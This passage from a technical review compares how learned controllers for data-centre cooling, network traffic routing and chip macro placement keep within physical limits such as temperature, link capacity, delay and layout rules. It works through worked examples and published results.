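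A policy trained from records chooses actions by their estimated value, which can be far too high for actions that rarely appear in the records. On a live system the policy would try such an action and learn that it was bad, but offline nothing corrects the error. Zhan and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty equal to the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. If the recorded fan speed was 70%, the penalty for choosing 65% is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the penalty for choosing 40% is 0.3² = 0.09, which is 36 times as large.

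If this term dominated, the policy would copy the old controller. To let it move somewhat further from the records, the team also trained two models of the room, one that predicts the next change and one that predicts the same change in reverse. The two predictions should cancel out. Where they don't, the models are probably unreliable, and a further penalty steers the policy away from those situations.

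The system averages each of the policy's outputs with the previous four and sends the result directly to the cooling units. It has no step that predicts a command's effect and blocks the command if that effect would be unsafe. Safety therefore depends on what the policy learned and on the inspections before deployment.

### From four units to the whole room

The data centre's operator at first let the team control only four air-cooling units in each room, and allowed more after the early tests went well. The savings below are reductions in the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy use to the servers' energy use, compared with conventional controllers.

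| Units under the policy | Saving, room A | Saving, room B | Length of the tests in each room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% | Three tests of 6.5 to 7.5 hours |
| 6 | 16% | 16% | Six days |
| All (11 in A, 10 in B) | 21% | 20% | 24 hours in A, 55 hours in B |

This is a sensible way to introduce a learned controller, because while the policy ran four units, conventional controllers ran the other six or seven and could react if the room became too warm. The early hours are therefore weaker evidence about the policy's safety than the later ones.

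More units save more energy, perhaps partly because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. Two fans at half speed move as much air as one at full speed and use a quarter of the power, so a policy that controls more fans has more ways to divide the airflow among them.

Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the temperature limit in more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024. This is a strong result for a live data centre, but it does not prove that violations cannot happen. It covers only the loads and faults that occurred in two rooms in one year, and a record of this length can only put an upper bound on how often violations happen. The conventional controllers also stayed below 25 °C in a two-week comparison, so avoiding violations was already normal in these rooms.

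In a two-day comparison, the policy ran the fans slower, opened the water valves slightly further and kept the cold aisles a little cooler than the conventional controllers did. Controllers trained to maximise a reward often push the temperature towards the limit, but the smooth penalty and the policy's closeness to recorded actions both favour cooler operation. Opening the valves could have shifted energy use to the chillers, which were not measured. The team checked for this when the policy took over all the units, and saw no noticeable change in chilled-water pump speed or water temperature.

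The operator would not have tolerated experiments with riskier methods, so the team compared methods on a testbed with 22 servers, one cooling unit and a stricter limit of 22 °C. Each method ran for six hours at each of three loads. Two other learned controllers used less energy than some of their rivals but broke the limit, while Zhan's policy stayed within it at all three loads. Making the temperature penalty 5 or 10 times as heavy caused no violations and changed energy use only slightly. Controllers with fixed penalties are usually much more sensitive to the penalty's weight, and the closeness term may be steadying this policy. But the team tested each weight in only one six-hour run at each of two loads.

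### What the savings are percentages of

The headline savings of the three designs look comparable, but they refer to different amounts of energy.

| Design | Where tested | Saving | Share of which energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening with networks | Two working chiller plants | 9% and 13% | The chiller plant |
| Correction with a heat balance | Simulated data halls | 18–26.6% | Servers and cooling together |
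| Offline learning | Two working server rooms | 14–21% | The air-cooling units only |

In Zhan's room A, the air-cooling units used about 25 kW and the servers about 550 kW. A 21% saving in cooling power is therefore about 5 kW, or 1% of the servers' power. Ullah and colleagues found that, across the field, the reported savings of different families of methods overlap almost completely, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

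The designs respond differently when a limit changes. If an operator lowers the maximum from 25 to 24 °C, the screen and the heat-balance filter need only one new number and apply it to the next decision, while Zhan's policy has to be retrained with a new reward. Engineers can also inspect the prediction that led a filter to pass or reject a command. Zhan's design has the best safety record on live equipment, so the most promising combination seems to be a policy trained offline, with a heat-balance filter checking its commands. The filter would seldom need to reject one, because the policy already stays close to past operation.

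### Liquid cooling and loads that change in seconds

All these designs assume that conditions change slowly. Luo's and Zhan's controllers act every five minutes, and Wang's acts every 15. Zhan's averaging slows the response further. If the policy's preferred fan speed jumps from 40% to 90%, the first command is 50%, and the command takes another 20 minutes to reach 90%.

Large AI systems can change their load much faster. They often use liquid cooling, in which a coolant carries heat directly away from the processors. Phaidra, the cooling-control company, says thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds when a large job starts. Conventional controllers respond only after the coolant warms, which Phaidra says is three to five minutes late. Operators compensate by constantly overcooling.

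Phaidra's controller reads the electrical power of the server racks, which rises before the coolant warms up, and adjusts the coolant set-points in advance. The company says this cuts the delay to less than 10 seconds in production, and it reports a 75 to 80% cut in temperature overshoots. These figures come from a press release about a joint project with its customers and Nvidia, all of whom have a commercial interest in the result. The cut in overshoots also doesn't show whether temperatures stayed within their limits. An 8 °C overshoot would still be 1.6 to 2 °C after such a cut, which is too much for some systems.

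Independent work on liquid cooling is more detailed but mostly covers slower changes. In *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) applied a screen much like Luo's to a year of records from Frontier, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For every ten-minute interval, they considered warming the supply water by up to 1.5 °C and reducing the flow in each cooling loop by up to 10%. They discarded changes that broke fixed rules, such as a maximum supply temperature and a minimum amount of heat removed. They then used a learned model to estimate how much power the remaining changes would have saved.

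The model found about 85 MWh of excess energy use in the year, and the permitted changes could have recovered up to 96% of it. But this was a replay of old data that kept the temperature of the returning water fixed, and in the real system that temperature would change. If water enters at 20 °C and leaves at 30 °C, raising the entry temperature by 1.5 °C and cutting the flow by 10% would raise the return temperature to about 32.6 °C, since the processors still give off the same heat. The replay doesn't test whether the equipment could operate at that temperature.

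A second paper by Jadhav and Liu, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), uses a physical model of the same cooling system that does calculate the return temperature. The possible savings were much larger. Reducing the flow alone saved 20.4% of the energy, and adjusting the supply temperature as well raised the saving to 30.1%. Limiting how quickly the equipment could change its settings lowered it to 27.8%.

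The two results differ so much partly because they use different baselines. In the first paper, the learned model defined normal energy use from Frontier's own records, so it could only find intervals that were worse than usual. The physical model showed that the usual operation was itself wasteful, with 2.9 times as much water flowing as the temperature limits required. A model trained only on the records would treat that excess flow as normal. The physical model helps identify wasted energy in the same way that the heat balance helped Wang and colleagues with overheating.

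The extra flow also protects against sudden increases in load, which the second model can't show because it calculates only settled conditions. Suppose water enters at 25 °C and returns at 30 °C. With the flow cut by a factor of 2.9, the same heat would raise the return temperature to 39.5 °C. If the load then doubled before the pumps could respond, the return temperature would rise towards 54 °C, compared with 35 °C at the original flow. Prediction errors reduce this margin further. *Grid-Interactive Thermal Management of AI Data Centers via Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that when a data centre cuts its cooling to relieve the power grid, even a minor error can immediately make it breach its service agreements.

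In a real plant, the minimum flow has to be enough for the highest load that could arrive before the pumps speed up. Keeping this extra flow gives up part of the 27.8% saving. A controller that reads rack power and responds within seconds would need less extra flow than one that responds only after the water warms. Researchers can study faster control in *LC-Opt*, which simulates a plant based on Frontier and lets a controller adjust the coolant valves of individual cabinets as the workload changes.

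## Keeping traffic within link capacity and delay limits

A routing controller that knows the demands between sites can use arithmetic to check whether traffic fits within link capacity. It has to predict delay and packet loss, which are harder to check because they depend on queues inside the routers.

### Demands, paths and split ratios

Traffic engineering means deciding how much traffic takes each route through a network. The simplest approach sends all traffic along the shortest path. Alam, Kolar and Thottan (2024), in *Towards AI/ML-Driven Network Traffic Engineering*, a survey from Amazon Web Services, point out that this congests a few links while others have spare capacity.

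Many large operators therefore use a central controller that sees the whole network. From the demands and a few candidate paths for each, it computes the split ratios. For every link, the plan must satisfy

sum of D × x over all paths that cross the link ≤ C,

where D is the size of a demand, x is the share of it that takes the path, and C is the link's capacity.

Suppose 10 Gbit/s links join sites A, B and C in a triangle. A needs to send 12 Gbit/s to C and 5 to B, and B needs to send 6 to C. A's traffic for C can go directly or through B. If 75% goes directly, the direct link carries 9 Gbit/s, the A–B link carries 3 + 5 = 8 and the B–C link carries 3 + 6 = 9, so every link is within capacity. If only 60% goes directly, the B–C link receives 4.8 + 6 = 10.8 Gbit/s and drops some of it.

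This arithmetic assumes that traffic can divide in any proportion. Alam and colleagues note that operators may keep a large flow on one path, because splitting it can make packets arrive out of order. If a path has room for 7 Gbit/s and each flow needs 5 Gbit/s, the path can carry only one flow, although the arithmetic would allow 1.4. Zhang and colleagues stress that when a method treats such choices as continuous, its designers can claim exact compliance only for the plan it sends after rounding or repair.

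### Scaling everything down

A neural network's raw outputs may overload some links. The simplest repair, global scaling, divides every allocation by the highest load-to-capacity ratio on any link, which brings all links within capacity.

Mao and colleagues give an example of how wasteful global scaling can be. Three links have a capacity of 1 and a fourth has a capacity of 100. All are full except one small link, which carries 1.5. The highest ratio of load to capacity is therefore 1.5, so global scaling divides all traffic by 1.5. The overloaded link drops to 1, but the large link drops from 100 to about 67, so the network loses about 33 units there to remove an excess of 0.5.

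Global scaling also disrupts training. A small change on one minor link can sharply cut the whole network's throughput. After scaling, the link that caused the problem is full but no longer overloaded, so the training algorithm gets little signal to reduce traffic there. Mao and colleagues report that the bottleneck keeps moving from link to link and training stalls.

A milder version scales down the traffic on each path only by the worst overload on that path's own links. The large link in the example then keeps its 100 units if none of its traffic also crosses the overloaded link. But a long path crosses more links, so it is more likely to include an overloaded one, and this biases training towards short paths. In a test that included link failures, this version put 98.9% of the delivered traffic on single-link paths, although networks need the longer paths as backups.

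Another option is to repair a neural network's proposed allocations with a few rounds of conventional optimisation, as *Teal* (2022) does. *Teal* was several orders of magnitude faster than the production solver on traffic data from Microsoft's network. The repair reduces overloads, but a fixed number of rounds isn't guaranteed to remove them all.

### Reserving each link's capacity

Mao and colleagues avoid the repair by changing what the neural network decides. Instead of dividing each demand among paths, it divides each link's capacity among the paths that cross it. Their method, called gated reservation, works in three steps:

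1. The neural network gives each path a score on every link it crosses, plus one score for the path as a whole.
2. Each link adds the two scores for every path that crosses it and converts the totals into shares of its capacity. A path with total score s gets eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all the paths on that link, so the shares are positive and add up to one.
3. Each path may carry only the smallest amount reserved for it on any of its links.

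This keeps traffic within capacity because the reservations on a link add up to its capacity, and no path carries more than its reservation there. The guarantee holds for any scores, even those of an untrained network. Training affects only how well the plan uses the capacity.

The path-wide score matters because of the third step. In the triangle, the path from A to C through B shares the A–B link with A's traffic for B, and the B–C link with B's traffic for C. With equal scores, the path gets 5 Gbit/s on each link. Suppose the operator wants it to carry 8 Gbit/s in case the direct A–C link fails.

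| Change to the scores | Reserved on A–B | Reserved on B–C | Path can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Add 1.39 on A–B only | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Add 1.39 to the path-wide score | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Raising the score on one link takes 3 Gbit/s from A's traffic and gives it to B, with no gain. If training adjusted only single-link scores, the first of the two required changes would therefore bring no benefit. Adjusting the path-wide score makes both changes at once.

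The neural network reaches its final scores in seven rounds. In each round, it calculates what the current plan would deliver under every failure scenario on a list, then adjusts the scores. Mao and colleagues trained versions with each method of keeping traffic within capacity and compared their throughput when there were no failures. The B4 network has 12 sites and GEANT has 22.

| Method | Throughput on B4, % of optimum | Throughput on GEANT, % of optimum |
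|---|---|---|
| Global scaling | 17 | 13 |
| Scaling each path | 88 | 64 |
| Reservation without path-wide scores | 70 | 47 |
| Gated reservation | 96 | 97 |

All four methods keep every link within capacity when the demands are known, so they differ only in how much traffic gets through. Reservation without path-wide scores did worse than scaling each path, so the scores are essential. When the aim was to maximise average throughput over the failure scenarios, gated reservation came within 0.3% of the optimum on B4 and within 1.2% on a 17-site network. These results are very good, but they come from simulations, and the traffic for the larger networks was synthetic.

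### When the forecast is wrong or a link fails

Gated reservation keeps the planned traffic within capacity, but the actual traffic can differ. In the triangle with 75% of A's traffic for C going directly, suppose B has 8 Gbit/s for C instead of the planned 6. If the routers keep applying the same split ratios, the B–C link receives 11 Gbit/s and drops 1 Gbit/s. If the routers instead enforce the reservations as maximum rates, the link stays within capacity, but some traffic is delayed or dropped at its source. Enforcing the rates at the source at least lets the operator choose which traffic to delay or drop.

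Mao and colleagues tested changes in demand by adding random noise to the inputs. With a standard deviation of 30%, the plans on B4 mostly stayed within 5% of the optimum. But the neural network appears to have received the altered demands as its input, so the test shows that it can handle unfamiliar demands, but not what happens when the actual traffic differs from the forecast. Mao and colleagues suggest listing several possible sets of demands as scenarios, which would address this problem, but they haven't tested it.

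Other learned methods address forecast errors during training. *FIGRET* (2024) uses a training objective that accounts for traffic bursts. On networks with highly variable traffic, it had 41 to 54% fewer serious congestion events caused by bursts than an earlier learned method, which still leaves about half of them.

The simplest protection is to leave some capacity unused. To leave room for a 35% rise in demand, the plan can fill a link to at most 74% of its capacity, since 1/1.35 ≈ 0.74. Unused capacity is expensive. Bothra and colleagues report that a large cloud provider can save more than $100 million a year by improving efficiency by a few per cent.

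Faster planning reduces the error because the plan uses more recent demands. Bothra and colleagues found that traffic shifts by about 20% while an exact solver runs. On a graphics processor, Mao's method took 7 milliseconds for B4 and 68 milliseconds for a 50-site network. The larger network took 177 seconds on a single processor thread, so the method's speed on that network depends on the hardware.

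Operators need to plan for failures in advance, because some traffic is lost before any controller can react. In another example from Mao and colleagues, two sites send 15 and 12.5 units to the same destination. Each has a direct link that may fail, and they share a safe detour. If both direct links fail, one plan delivers 5 and 2.5 units, an average loss of 73.3%. A second plan divides the detour more evenly, delivering 4.1 and 3.4 units, an average loss of 72.7%, but it leaves the first site slightly short even when nothing has failed. An operator who plans only for the worst case would accept that shortfall to reduce the loss by 0.6 percentage points, a difference few customers would notice.

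In this model a failure only removes traffic, so the surviving links stay within capacity. Real routers often move traffic to a backup path at once, and Bothra and colleagues say this rerouting can differ from what the controller would have chosen. If the direct link in the triangle fails and the routers send its 9 Gbit/s through B, the A–B link receives 17 Gbit/s and the B–C link receives 18 Gbit/s. Both links stay overloaded until the controller makes a new plan or the senders slow down.

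Links can also lose part of their capacity. Bothra and colleagues saw hundreds of capacity changes a day in one large cloud network. If a link drops from 10 to 6 Gbit/s, reservations totaling 10 Gbit/s exceed its capacity until the next plan. The capacity in the calculation is therefore a measurement that can be out of date, like the demands.

### Why delay needs a prediction

A link can be within its capacity and still deliver packets too late. Packets arrive at irregular intervals, so queues form even when the link is fast enough on average. Dinh, Quang and Leguay (2024), in *Towards Safe Load Balancing based on Control Barrier Functions*, model the average delay on a link as

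travel time + 1/(c − l),

where c is the number of packets the link can send per second and l is the number that arrive. A 6 Mbit/s link can send 500 packets of 1,500 bytes per second. The queueing term is 4 milliseconds at 50% load, 20 at 90%, 40 at 95% and 200 at 99%. If the travel time is 20 milliseconds and the limit is 40, the link reaches its delay limit at 90% load.

This formula would let an operator turn the delay limit into a capacity limit of 90% and go back to arithmetic, but only if traffic arrives in a particular random pattern. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not follow that pattern. On the public internet, the controller also doesn't know how much other traffic is using the link. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Singh, Marouani and colleagues, 2025) simulates this situation with a controller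 that can detect the other traffic only through its effect on delay and loss.

Packet loss needs its own limit because delay stops rising once a queue is full. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, a router's queue holds 100 packets, which the 6 Mbit/s link clears in about 200 milliseconds if each packet is 1,500 bytes. If senders don't slow down, the queueing delay is about 200 milliseconds whether they send at 1.1 or 2 times the link's capacity, but loss rises from 9% to 50%.

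### Early filters for load balancing

Dinh and colleagues, at Huawei, built one of the first safety filters for learned load balancing. They simulated a company with a headquarters and three branches, connected by a private line and the public internet. The learned policy chose how to split traffic between the two connections and received a higher reward for lower delay, while the filter enforced only link capacity.

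If the proposed split would overload a link, the filter tries up to 20,000 random variations of it and picks the closest one that keeps every link within capacity. If it finds none, it picks the variation with the smallest overload. A random search can miss a safe split, so the filter gives no strict guarantee. Dinh and colleagues describe the guarantees as hard, but they also call the chosen action only "quasi-guaranteed" to be safe.

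The best version of the search focused on traffic that crossed overloaded links, and with it the simulated network rejected no traffic during training. Policies trained without a filter caused overloads while learning but stayed within capacity in tests after training. The filter therefore helped mainly during training, when operators would be most worried about letting a policy act on a live network.

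A longer version, *Safe Load Balancing in Software-Defined-Networking* (Dinh, Quang and Leguay, 2024), tests the approach in a simulator that models individual packets. It also mentions that Huawei's controller collects router statistics every five minutes. A filter using those statistics checks capacity against demands that may be five minutes old.

### Ranking voice above video

Bista, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aware Multi-Class QoS Control in SD-WAN via Ensemble-Based Neural CBFs*, use a filter to limit delay and loss directly. They simulate two company sites joined by a private line and an internet connection. Voice calls can have at most 40 milliseconds of delay and 1% loss, and video at most 60 milliseconds and 3%. All other traffic is best effort, with no delay or loss limit. Once a second, the controller chooses what share of each traffic class to send over the private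 line.

Five neural networks predict the next second's delay and loss for each proposed action. As in the cooling controller of Luo and colleagues, the filter adds a multiple of the standard deviation of these predictions to their average. The multiple is 0.15 at medium load and 0.3 at high load, compared with 1 for the cooling controller. If prediction errors followed a bell curve, an action that barely passed at high load would break the limit 38% of the time, compared with 16% if the multiple were 1.

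If the filter predicts a violation, it tries other values for one share at a time, within a limited distance of the current value, and goes through the three shares up to twice. It compares candidates by how far each would exceed the voice limits, and considers video only if they are about equal on voice. For example, it would choose a candidate that makes voice 1 millisecond late and video 30 milliseconds late over one that makes voice 2 milliseconds late and keeps video on time. A strict ranking of voice over video always allows such trades, which a company may not want during an important video meeting.

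To avoid unnecessary corrections, the filter also lets an action through if the total predicted violation is below 3.2 milliseconds, so a voice delay of 43 milliseconds can pass. When no candidate meets all the limits, the filter sends the least bad one it found.

During training, the learning algorithm records the corrected action instead of the proposed one, and the reward includes a penalty for violations. The share of actions that needed correction fell from about 35% to about 15%. The table shows the percentage of compliance after training for this method, for the same learning method trained and run without a filter, and for an older published method with its own barrier filter.

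| Load and method | Voice | Video | Voice and video together | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, with filter | 99.8 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 41.5 |
| Medium, without filter | 93.6 | 93.4 | 88.3 | 96.5 |
| Medium, older method | 99.3 | 93.0 | 92.7 | 75.5 |
| High, with filter | 90.2 | 79.0 | 73.5 | 54.9 |
| High, without filter | 85.1 | 73.6 | 63.2 | 52.2 |
| High, older method | 95.8 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 83.9 |

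Under high load, the voice and video limits held at the same time 73.5% of the time with the filter and 63.2% without it. The filter clearly helped, but at least one limit still failed more than a quarter of the time. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because the load was 70 to 85% of the combined capacity, with periodic congestion. Bista and colleagues don't report how often the filter missed an available safe action.

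Compliance for unprotected, best-effort traffic fell most at medium load, from 96.5% to 41.5%. The older method kept it at 75.5% and met the voice and video limits almost as often, so many companies would probably prefer it at that load. One possible remedy is to rank best-effort traffic third, so that among candidates that meet both the voice and video limits, the filter chooses the one that leaves the most room for other traffic.

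The filter's design also strongly affected the results. Under high load, it normally tried 11 values for each share. With 15 values, voice and video compliance rose to 81.6%, but with 7 it was 42.0%, far below the result with no filter. With one prediction network instead of five, compliance was 60.6%, slightly worse than with no filter. With ten networks, voice compliance dropped to 72.9% while video rose to 98.6%, although the filter ranks voice first. The ranking applies to predicted violations, so it can't protect voice from errors in the predictions. Each test covered only 1,000 one-second steps, so chance may also explain some of these differences.

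Bista and colleagues' filter only requires the predicted margins to be non-negative one second ahead, and its model is learned, so the usual proof for barrier functions doesn't apply. They explicitly don't claim formal invariance, which would mean that the network never leaves its safe set, and they leave a proof over many steps to future work.

### Learned routing in production networks

The operators' papers describe production systems that mostly use conventional optimisation. Google's B4 network and Microsoft's SWAN system both began with approximate solvers that don't use learning, according to Bothra and colleagues, whose team includes Google engineers. Their new solver, GATE, also runs on graphics processors, but it solves the problem directly instead of training a neural network to imitate the solution. It was 4 to 10 times faster than the best existing methods on recorded traffic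 from two large cloud networks.

Several learned methods have done well on recorded data from production networks. *Teal* used Microsoft's traffic, and *FIGRET* reduced the average load on the busiest link by 9 to 34% compared with the method Google uses in its Jupiter data centres. None of these papers reports a learned controller setting split ratios for live customer traffic across a wide-area network, but companies don't publish everything they run, so such controllers may exist.

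Alam and colleagues at Amazon Web Services wrote in 2024 that learned systems had an "arguably underwhelming" record of automated action in networking. They found that such systems usually watch one link or device and raise an alert or make a local decision. Routing is harder because a change on one link can shift traffic across the whole network. Demand can also jump without warning, for example when a customer releases a popular game without the cloud provider knowing the schedule.

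Networks also gain and lose links, which can make a trained model out of date. *Geminet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a learned method designed for changing layouts. Mao and colleagues trained one model on two networks and applied it to three others without retraining. On the largest of those three, with 142 sites, its plans were within 8% of the optimum. The capacity guarantee still holds on a new network because it doesn't depend on training, so an outdated model wastes capacity but its plans don't overload links.

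Singh and colleagues say operators hesitate to use machine learning because outages are costly and most models are hard to interpret. They therefore turned learned policies into short formulas that engineers can read. One formula sent more traffic to the internet connection when it was losing more packets. Although this looks like a mistake, they suggest that other senders slow down after losses, which leaves capacity for new traffic. An engineer who sees the formula can decide whether to rely on that behaviour. Before deploying a trained policy, engineers can also search for the traffic demands it handles worst.

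Operators can sometimes make production networks more reliable without machine learning. Alibaba Cloud's *ZooRoute* (2026) continually probes alternative paths and moves traffic to a working one when a failure occurs. Over 26 months of deployment, it cut total outage time by 93%.

Learned control has come closer to production in congestion control, which sets how fast each sender transmits rather than which path its traffic takes. *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs* describes a learned policy that ran on network cards in a live cluster. The cards couldn't run the original neural network fast enough, so the researchers converted it into decision trees, which ran 500 times faster with almost no loss of quality. A central routing controller has far more time for each decision, but its mistakes can affect the whole network.

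## Placing chip components without breaking layout rules

Chip components stay where the program places them, so checking a layout doesn't require forecasting weather or traffic. The two difficulties are placing every component without running out of room and judging early how well the finished chip will work.

### Macros, cells and wires

Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that designers divide a chip into dozens of modules, such as a memory subsystem or a compute unit. Each module contains macros, which are large components such as memories, and standard cells, which are tiny logic gates. A large module can have a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. The netlist specifies which components must be wired together, and each group of connected points is called a net.

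Shorter wires generally reduce power use and signal delay. Before any wires exist, programs estimate the wire length of each net, a set of points to be connected, by adding the width and height of the smallest rectangle that encloses its points. For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6), the estimate is 3 + 5 = 8. The total for all nets is the half-perimeter wirelength.

Density is the share of an area that components cover. Congestion is the number of wires that must cross an area relative to the room for them. Timing concerns whether signals arrive before their deadlines, and slack is the time they have to spare. A signal due at 900 picoseconds that arrives at 1,000 has a slack of −100 picoseconds. Engineers report the worst negative slack and the total negative slack, which is the sum of the negative slacks across the circuit. The factory's design rules set minimum widths and spacings for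 the shapes it produces.

### One macro at a time

Much of the work on learned placement follows Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, whose method Google later named AlphaChip. In the 2020 version, Mirhoseini and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The program divides the module's area into a grid, on average about 30 by 30 cells, and sorts the macros from largest to smallest.
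2. For each macro, the policy assigns a probability to every grid cell. A mask removes the forbidden cells, and the macro goes to the most likely remaining one.
3. After the last macro, a conventional method places clusters of standard cells, treating the wires as springs that pull connected clusters together.
4. The program calculates a reward of −(wirelength + 0.01 × congestion). Every earlier step earns zero.

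The public version of the code, Circuit Training, also subtracts density from the reward, according to *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego.

| Quantity | Mask | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between macros | Forbids it | No effect |
| Areas reserved for other uses | Forbids them | No effect |
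| Density | Forbids more than 0.6 in a grid cell | Only in the public version |
| Congestion | No effect | Lowers the reward |
| Wirelength | No effect | Lowers the reward |
| Timing and power | No effect | Only indirectly, through wirelength |

Congestion only lowers the reward, so a more congested layout can still earn a higher reward if its wires are shorter. For one module, Mirhoseini and colleagues report layouts with congestion scores of 1.21 and 0.87. That difference changes the reward by 0.0034, about as much as 7% more wire would. The score is also an average over the most congested tenth of the grid cells. On a 900-cell grid, one cell might need twice the wiring room it has while the other 89 in that tenth use 60% of theirs. The average would be only about 62%, even though the router couldn't fit the wires through that one cell.

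The reward leaves out timing and power because measuring them is slow. Training needs hundreds of thousands of layouts, and a commercial tool can take many hours to evaluate one. The reward therefore uses wirelength and congestion as quick proxies for the real goals.

A single reward at the end also makes it hard to tell which of a hundred decisions was a bad one. *MaskPlace* (Lai, Mu and Luo, 2022) instead gives a reward after each macro is placed, based on how much wire that macro adds.

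### Masks and legalisation

Simple arithmetic is enough to rule out overlap exactly. If a placed macro covers a row from a to b, a new macro of width w overlaps it whenever the new left edge is greater than a − w and less than b. In two dimensions, macros overlap only if they overlap both horizontally and vertically. *RollPlace* (2026) stores the result as a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that also excludes positions beyond the chip's edge. Like the capacity reservations in routing, the mask prevents overlap even with an untrained policy. Some other learned placers only penalise density, so they can produce overlapping macros during training.

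The mask is exact only if the grid represents each macro's full size. A macro 2.3 cells wide has to count as 3 cells wide, which wastes almost a quarter of the space reserved for it. A program that doesn't round up has to correct the positions later.

Mirhoseini and colleagues correct the layout by moving each macro to the nearest legal position that respects the minimum spacing. This correction is called legalisation and is a form of projection. If two macros in a row cover 1 to 5 and 4 to 8, moving the second to cover 5 to 9 removes the overlap.

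Many conventional placers depend heavily on legalisation, a later step that removes overlaps between components. DREAMPlace, for example, moves all the components at once to minimise wirelength plus a penalty for crowding, which allows some overlap. *MaskPlace* points out that legalisation can make the wires much longer, and that it may be impossible if the chip has too little free space.

### Running out of room

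Suppose a row 10 units wide has to hold two macros, each 4 units wide. Placing the first at 3 to 7 breaks no rule, but it leaves a gap of only 3 units on each side, so the mask for the second macro allows no positions, even though the row is wide enough for both with 2 units to spare. If left edges must be whole numbers, the first macro has seven possible positions, and only this one leaves no room for the second.

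As in the slow server hall, checking only the next step is not enough. A mask checks whether the current macro fits but does not account for the macros still to be placed.

Placing large macros first makes dead ends less likely. If the two macros are 6 and 3 units wide and the smaller goes first, four of its eight positions leave no room for the larger. If the larger goes first, only one of its five positions blocks the smaller. Ordering by size doesn't help when the macros are the same size, as all 133 are in the Ariane processor, a common test design.

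Training also needs a score for layouts that the policy gets stuck on and can't finish. Cheng and colleagues note that Circuit Training changed this score from −1 to −4. On large designs, the old score could favour getting stuck over finishing. In one of their tests, a finished layout scored −1.28, which is worse than the −1 the policy would have received for getting stuck.

One way out of a dead end is backtracking, which removes the last macro and tries it somewhere else. In the example, any other position for the first macro works. With enough time, backtracking finds a legal layout on the grid whenever one exists. But if macro 5 caused a problem that appears only at macro 90, simple backtracking first tries new positions for macros 89, 88 and so on. Just ten macros with 20 positions each have about 10 trillion combinations.

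Look-ahead is meant to avoid dead ends. *RollPlace* uses a quick rule to place all the remaining macros in trial runs. If a trial succeeds, the position is safe and the program has a complete layout to fall back on, like the stored plan in a predictive filter. If a trial fails, the position may still be safe, because another way of placing the remaining macros might have worked. The drawback is the computation needed to place all the remaining macros in each trial.

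Repair keeps the existing layout and shifts whatever is in the way. Moving the first macro from 3–7 to 2–6 opens a gap of 4 units for the second. This method usually takes the least computation, but in a crowded layout one shift can force many others, and the wires may get longer. The best default seems to be look-ahead during placement and repair at the end, with backtracking for the last few macros if they still don't fit.

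Sometimes a mask leaves no positions only because it enforces a preference on top of the layout rules. In *See it to Place it* (2026), a vision-language model suggests a region for a macro, and the program masks out everything else. If that region has no legal position left, the program ignores the suggestion and allows any legal position on the chip.

A program can also avoid dead ends by starting from a complete legal layout. *GPlaceRL* (2026) improves the positions of standard cells this way. At each step, its policy moves a cell to a legal empty site, swaps two cells or changes nothing. Changing nothing is always legal, so the policy always has a permitted action. However, another program has to supply the first layout. Each move also stays within a small area, so a poor overall arrangement may be hard to fix.

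### What the checking tools guarantee

After placement, other programs arrange the standard cells, build the network that distributes the clock signal, and route the wires. A design-rule checker then compares the shapes in the finished layout with the factory's written rules.

Of the four kinds of system, chip layout has the firmest guarantee on written rules. The other three need predictions for some of their limits. In chip layout, the checker examines the actual layout before the factory makes anything, and it doesn't have to finish within seconds or minutes. The guarantee is the same whether a person, a conventional program or an untrained network produced the layout.

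Checking only the finished layout also avoids errors from predicting rule violations earlier. Mirhoseini and colleagues point out that a model that predicts violations from the macro positions alone can be wrong, because later placement and routing can change the layout.

The guarantee covers only written rules, not quality. Cheng and colleagues took layouts from several placers through the full process, and nearly all the finished designs had no rule violations. The exception was one large design in a 7-nanometre technology. It had fewer than 200 spacing violations with every placer because the library's description of the macros showed a blocked area over a few connection points.

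Yet layouts that passed the same check differed widely in wire length and timing. For BlackParrot, a processor design with 220 macros, AlphaChip trained from scratch produced a 7-nanometre layout with 11.4 metres of wire and a total negative slack of 2,044 nanoseconds. A commercial placer's layout used 6.1 metres of wire and had a total negative slack of 240 nanoseconds. Engineers can also check timing before manufacture and reject a slow layout, but timing tools use models of signal delay, so the result again depends on how accurate the model is.

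### Short wires and late signals

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, tested whether good proxy scores lead to good chips. They used six placers, some of them learned, to lay out 20 circuits, then routed the layouts. Lower scores in the table are better, and the default placer of OpenROAD, an open-source design tool, scores 1 in every column.

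| Placer | Estimated macro wirelength | Final power | Worst lateness | Total lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.647 | 1.015 | 1.085 | 0.995 |
| ChiPFormer | 0.681 | 1.015 | 1.031 | 1.355 |
| AutoDMP | 0.698 | 1.013 | 1.196 | 1.540 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.836 | 1.062 | 1.121 | 1.311 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.857 | 1.015 | 1.112 | 1.025 |
| MaskPlace | 1.681 | 1.051 | 1.014 | 0.978 |

Five of the six methods beat the default placer on estimated macro wirelength, but all six produced layouts that used more power and whose slowest signal arrived later. MaskPlace had by far the worst wirelength of the six and the best timing. On one version of the Ariane processor, AutoDMP's macro wirelength was less than a fifth of MaskPlace's, but its total negative slack was almost eight times as large. Reducing total wirelength doesn't necessarily shorten the few paths that determine the chip's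 speed.

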